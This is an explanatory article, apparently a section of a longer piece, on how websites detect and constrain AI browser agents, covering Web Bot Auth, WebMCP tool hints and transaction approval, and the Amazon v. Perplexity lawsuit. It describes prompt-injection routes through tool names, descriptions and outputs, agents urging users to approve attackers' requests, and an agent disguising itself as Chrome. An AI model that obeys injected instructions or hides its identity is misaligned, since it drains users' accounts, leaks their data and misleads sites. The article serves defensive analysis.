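Perplexity's Comet browser relies on AI systems on the company's servers, but only the browser on the user's computer communicates with websites, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in a lawsuit over Comet. So when the assistant presses a button on Amazon, Amazon's server gets a request from the customer's computer and internet address, with the customer's cookie attached.

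Scripts on the page can look for other clues, but these aren't reliable. Browsers mark clicks from an input device as trusted and clicks produced by a page script as untrusted, but clicks that an extension makes through the browser's debugger are also marked as trusted. A site can also measure typing speed or the pointer's path, but a person using a screen reader or password manager may look more like software than a slow agent does. Amazon argued in its complaint against Perplexity that it had needed new detection systems to filter out Comet's traffic, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

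Agents in remote browsers are easier to notice, because their requests come from the provider's servers.

### Names and signatures

An agent could identify itself in the user-agent string, a line of text that every browser sends with its name and version. Amazon's terms require agents to do this. They also forbid agents from mimicking human behaviour or getting around tests that check for a human visitor, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*. But nothing verifies the string, so an agent can copy Chrome's, and a malicious program can copy a reputable agent's.

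Web Bot Auth, a scheme in development at the IETF, adds a signature that a site can check. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's address. The signature covers the site's host name and has an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it at a different site or after that time.

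Suppose a bank receives a signed request to transfer €500 to account 4417. The signature proves that software with a certain company's key recently signed a request to this bank. It doesn't prove that the customer wanted the transfer or who the customer is, which the bank still infers from the cookie. A hijacked agent signs an attacker's transfer just as it would sign one the customer asked for. The signature also may not cover the contents of the form, including the account number.

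Signing requests is harder for an agent in the user's everyday browser than for one in a remote browser. A company that runs remote browsers can keep the key on its servers. For a local agent, the company would have to either put a key on millions of computers, where people could extract it, or have its servers sign each request. The browser would also have to decide which requests to sign, because a page's scripts may keep sending requests long after the agent's click.

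Web Bot Auth can't detect an agent that doesn't sign its requests. It could still help against indirect prompt injection, because an agent that normally signs its requests would keep doing so after an attacker hijacked it. A bank that knew an agent was present could let it read the balance but ask the customer to confirm any transfer.

### Tools that a page offers

A site can also give agents something better to use than its menus and buttons. WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol) is a proposed browser interface through which a page offers tools to an agent. Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* describes the tools as JavaScript functions with a description in ordinary language and a structured list of inputs. A shop might declare one like this:

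```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "get_delivery_date",
  description: "Returns the delivery date of one order",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { order: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["order"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute: async ({ order }) => fetchDeliveryDate(order)
});
```

The model reads the name and description and decides whether to call the tool. If it does, the browser runs the function inside the shop's page. The function has the shop's origin, so the same-origin policy applies to it like any other script on the page, and the browser attaches the shop's cookie to its requests. The function's result then goes into the model's context window.

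By default, other websites and frames from other origins can't see or use a page's tools. The shop can give particular origins access by listing them in a setting called "exposedTo". Google (2026) warns website developers that even a read-only tool, such as one that returns a customer's favourite products, can reveal something about the customer to those origins.

Unlike a click, a call to the tool shows the page that an agent is acting. But the tool, like a scoped credential, limits the agent only if the agent can't also use the logged-in pages.

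Google (2026), in separate advice for developers of agents, describes two ways an injection can arrive through WebMCP. First, a hostile site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or inputs. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, by Victor Huang of Microsoft (November 2025), gives the hypothetical example of a weather tool whose name also tells the model to provide the user's location. Second, the output of a tool on an honest site can carry an injection if it includes text from strangers, such as comments.

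Sites can attach hints to their tools. One hint marks a tool's output as untrusted, another marks a tool as read-only, and a third marks actions with serious consequences, such as booking travel, so that the browser or agent can ask the user first. The site supplies these hints itself, and the documentation for agent-browser, a browser automation tool, notes that a page can lie about what its tools do. An honest shop's hints may protect the customer's account at that shop, but a hostile site can label a tool as read-only and use it to collect any private data the agent passes in.

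Google advises agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly indicate otherwise, and to work only with origins relevant to the task. It also suggests encoding untrusted output in Base64, which represents data with a limited set of characters, so that an attacker can't imitate the markers around it. This makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode the text and avoid following instructions in it, so the method depends on the same learned behaviour as other labels. An injection can easily fit within Google's recommended limit of 500 characters for a tool description, since Hossen's note was two sentences long.

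WebMCP isn't a W3C standard or on the path to becoming one. When Di Maio criticized the February 2026 draft on a W3C mailing list, its security and privacy section contained only a to-do note. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that by late August, Chrome was running a public trial planned for versions 149 to 156, Edge had the feature behind a setting, and Firefox and Safari hadn't committed to it.

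### Asking the customer again

A site can protect its most sensitive actions without detecting agents. It can ask for fresh authentication, meaning proof of identity beyond the login cookie, whenever anyone adds a payee, changes the account's email address or gives another company access. How much this helps against a hijacked agent depends on the kind of proof.

| What the site asks for | Can a hijacked agent supply it alone? | Does the customer see what they are approving? |
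|---|---|---|
| The password | Often, if the browser fills it in | No |
| A code sent by email | Yes, if the agent can read the mailbox | Only if the email gives the details and the customer reads it |
| A fingerprint or security key | Generally not | Usually only the name of the site |
| Approval in the site's phone app | Not unless the agent also controls the phone | Yes, if the app shows the details |

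A fingerprint proves that the customer is there, but not that they know what the agent is doing. Suppose a customer asks an agent to download a bank statement, but an injected instruction makes it add a payee instead. The browser asks for a fingerprint to confirm the customer's identity at bank.example.com. The customer expects the agent to need something from the bank, so they touch the sensor. The device signs a random number from the bank and the bank's origin, neither of which shows the customer that the request is about a payee.

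Transaction approval ties the customer's consent to a specific amount and recipient. The bank's server takes both from the request it is about to carry out, shows them in the bank's phone app, and accepts the approval for that payment only. European payment rules have required this link for most online payments since 2019. W3C's Secure Payment Confirmation does something similar in the browser, which shows the payee and amount in its own window and includes them in the data that the device signs.

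The details a user is asked to approve need to come from the server and appear somewhere the agent can't alter. An agent's summary isn't good enough, since in most of Hossen's blocked runs the agent recommended that the user approve the attacker's request. A confirmation window for a WebMCP tool is better because the browser can show the exact inputs, but the page's code still controls what the tool does with them.

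Even if the phone shows accurate details, the customer may not notice a fraud. If a customer asks an agent to pay a plumber €180 and an injection changes the account number, the phone correctly shows €180 and the new number, which the customer has no reason to recognize as wrong. Showing the account holder's name would help. The customer might also check the number against the invoice, but this fails if the attacker has altered the invoice.

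Sites can realistically ask users to confirm only rare, high-stakes actions. A mail provider can't demand a fingerprint every time someone opens a message, so these checks do little to stop an agent from reading private data and sending it elsewhere.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, making it a legal question whether an agent has to identify itself. Amazon had earlier sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Perplexity replied that an agent has its user's permissions, as Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports. The company also stressed that login details stay on the user's device.

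Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken both. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data they had obtained there. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later.

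On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, which the court read to mean a person. It considered Comet's assistant a tool, so the customer was the one accessing Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by itself count as entering Amazon's servers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the judges also worried Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

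The ruling doesn't settle whether agents must identify themselves. The court limited it to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the facts about Comet, and left other claims open. A court might rule differently on an agent in a remote browser, because the provider's own servers contact the website in that case. The court also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

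In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who used it to shop saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use what customers put in its secure storage without seeing their passwords.

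### Who may turn an agent away?

Perplexity objects that Amazon's position would let any platform shut out other companies' agents, whatever its customers want. Amazon has a clear motive to do so, because it has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and sells advertising. PYMNTS puts Amazon's advertising revenue for 2025 at about $68.6 billion, and Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" for those advertisements. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse, that it bypasses the personalized parts of the shop, has more to do with sales than with security. EFF argues more broadly that a law against computer break-ins shouldn't give companies a veto over the tools people use to read the web.

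Amazon replied in its request for a rehearing that site owners and the public bear the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents, and that owners are best placed to guard against them, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). When an injection makes an agent buy something, the shop may have to handle the refund without knowing that an agent was involved. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

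In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts part of each argument. He says site operators need the power to repel attacks but will claim more of it than they should. He also asks whether Amazon could now pursue the customers, since the court decided that they are the ones accessing the site. A customer might then be responsible for breaking an identification rule that their agent ignored without their knowledge.

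A website can require agents to identify themselves and still let them use customers' accounts. Amazon's terms require identification but also limit agents to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed both rules couldn't buy anything from a customer's account. If an agent loses access by identifying itself, its developer has a good reason not to let it do so. The shop then can't tell when an agent is buying, so it has to ask either every customer for phone approval or none of them.
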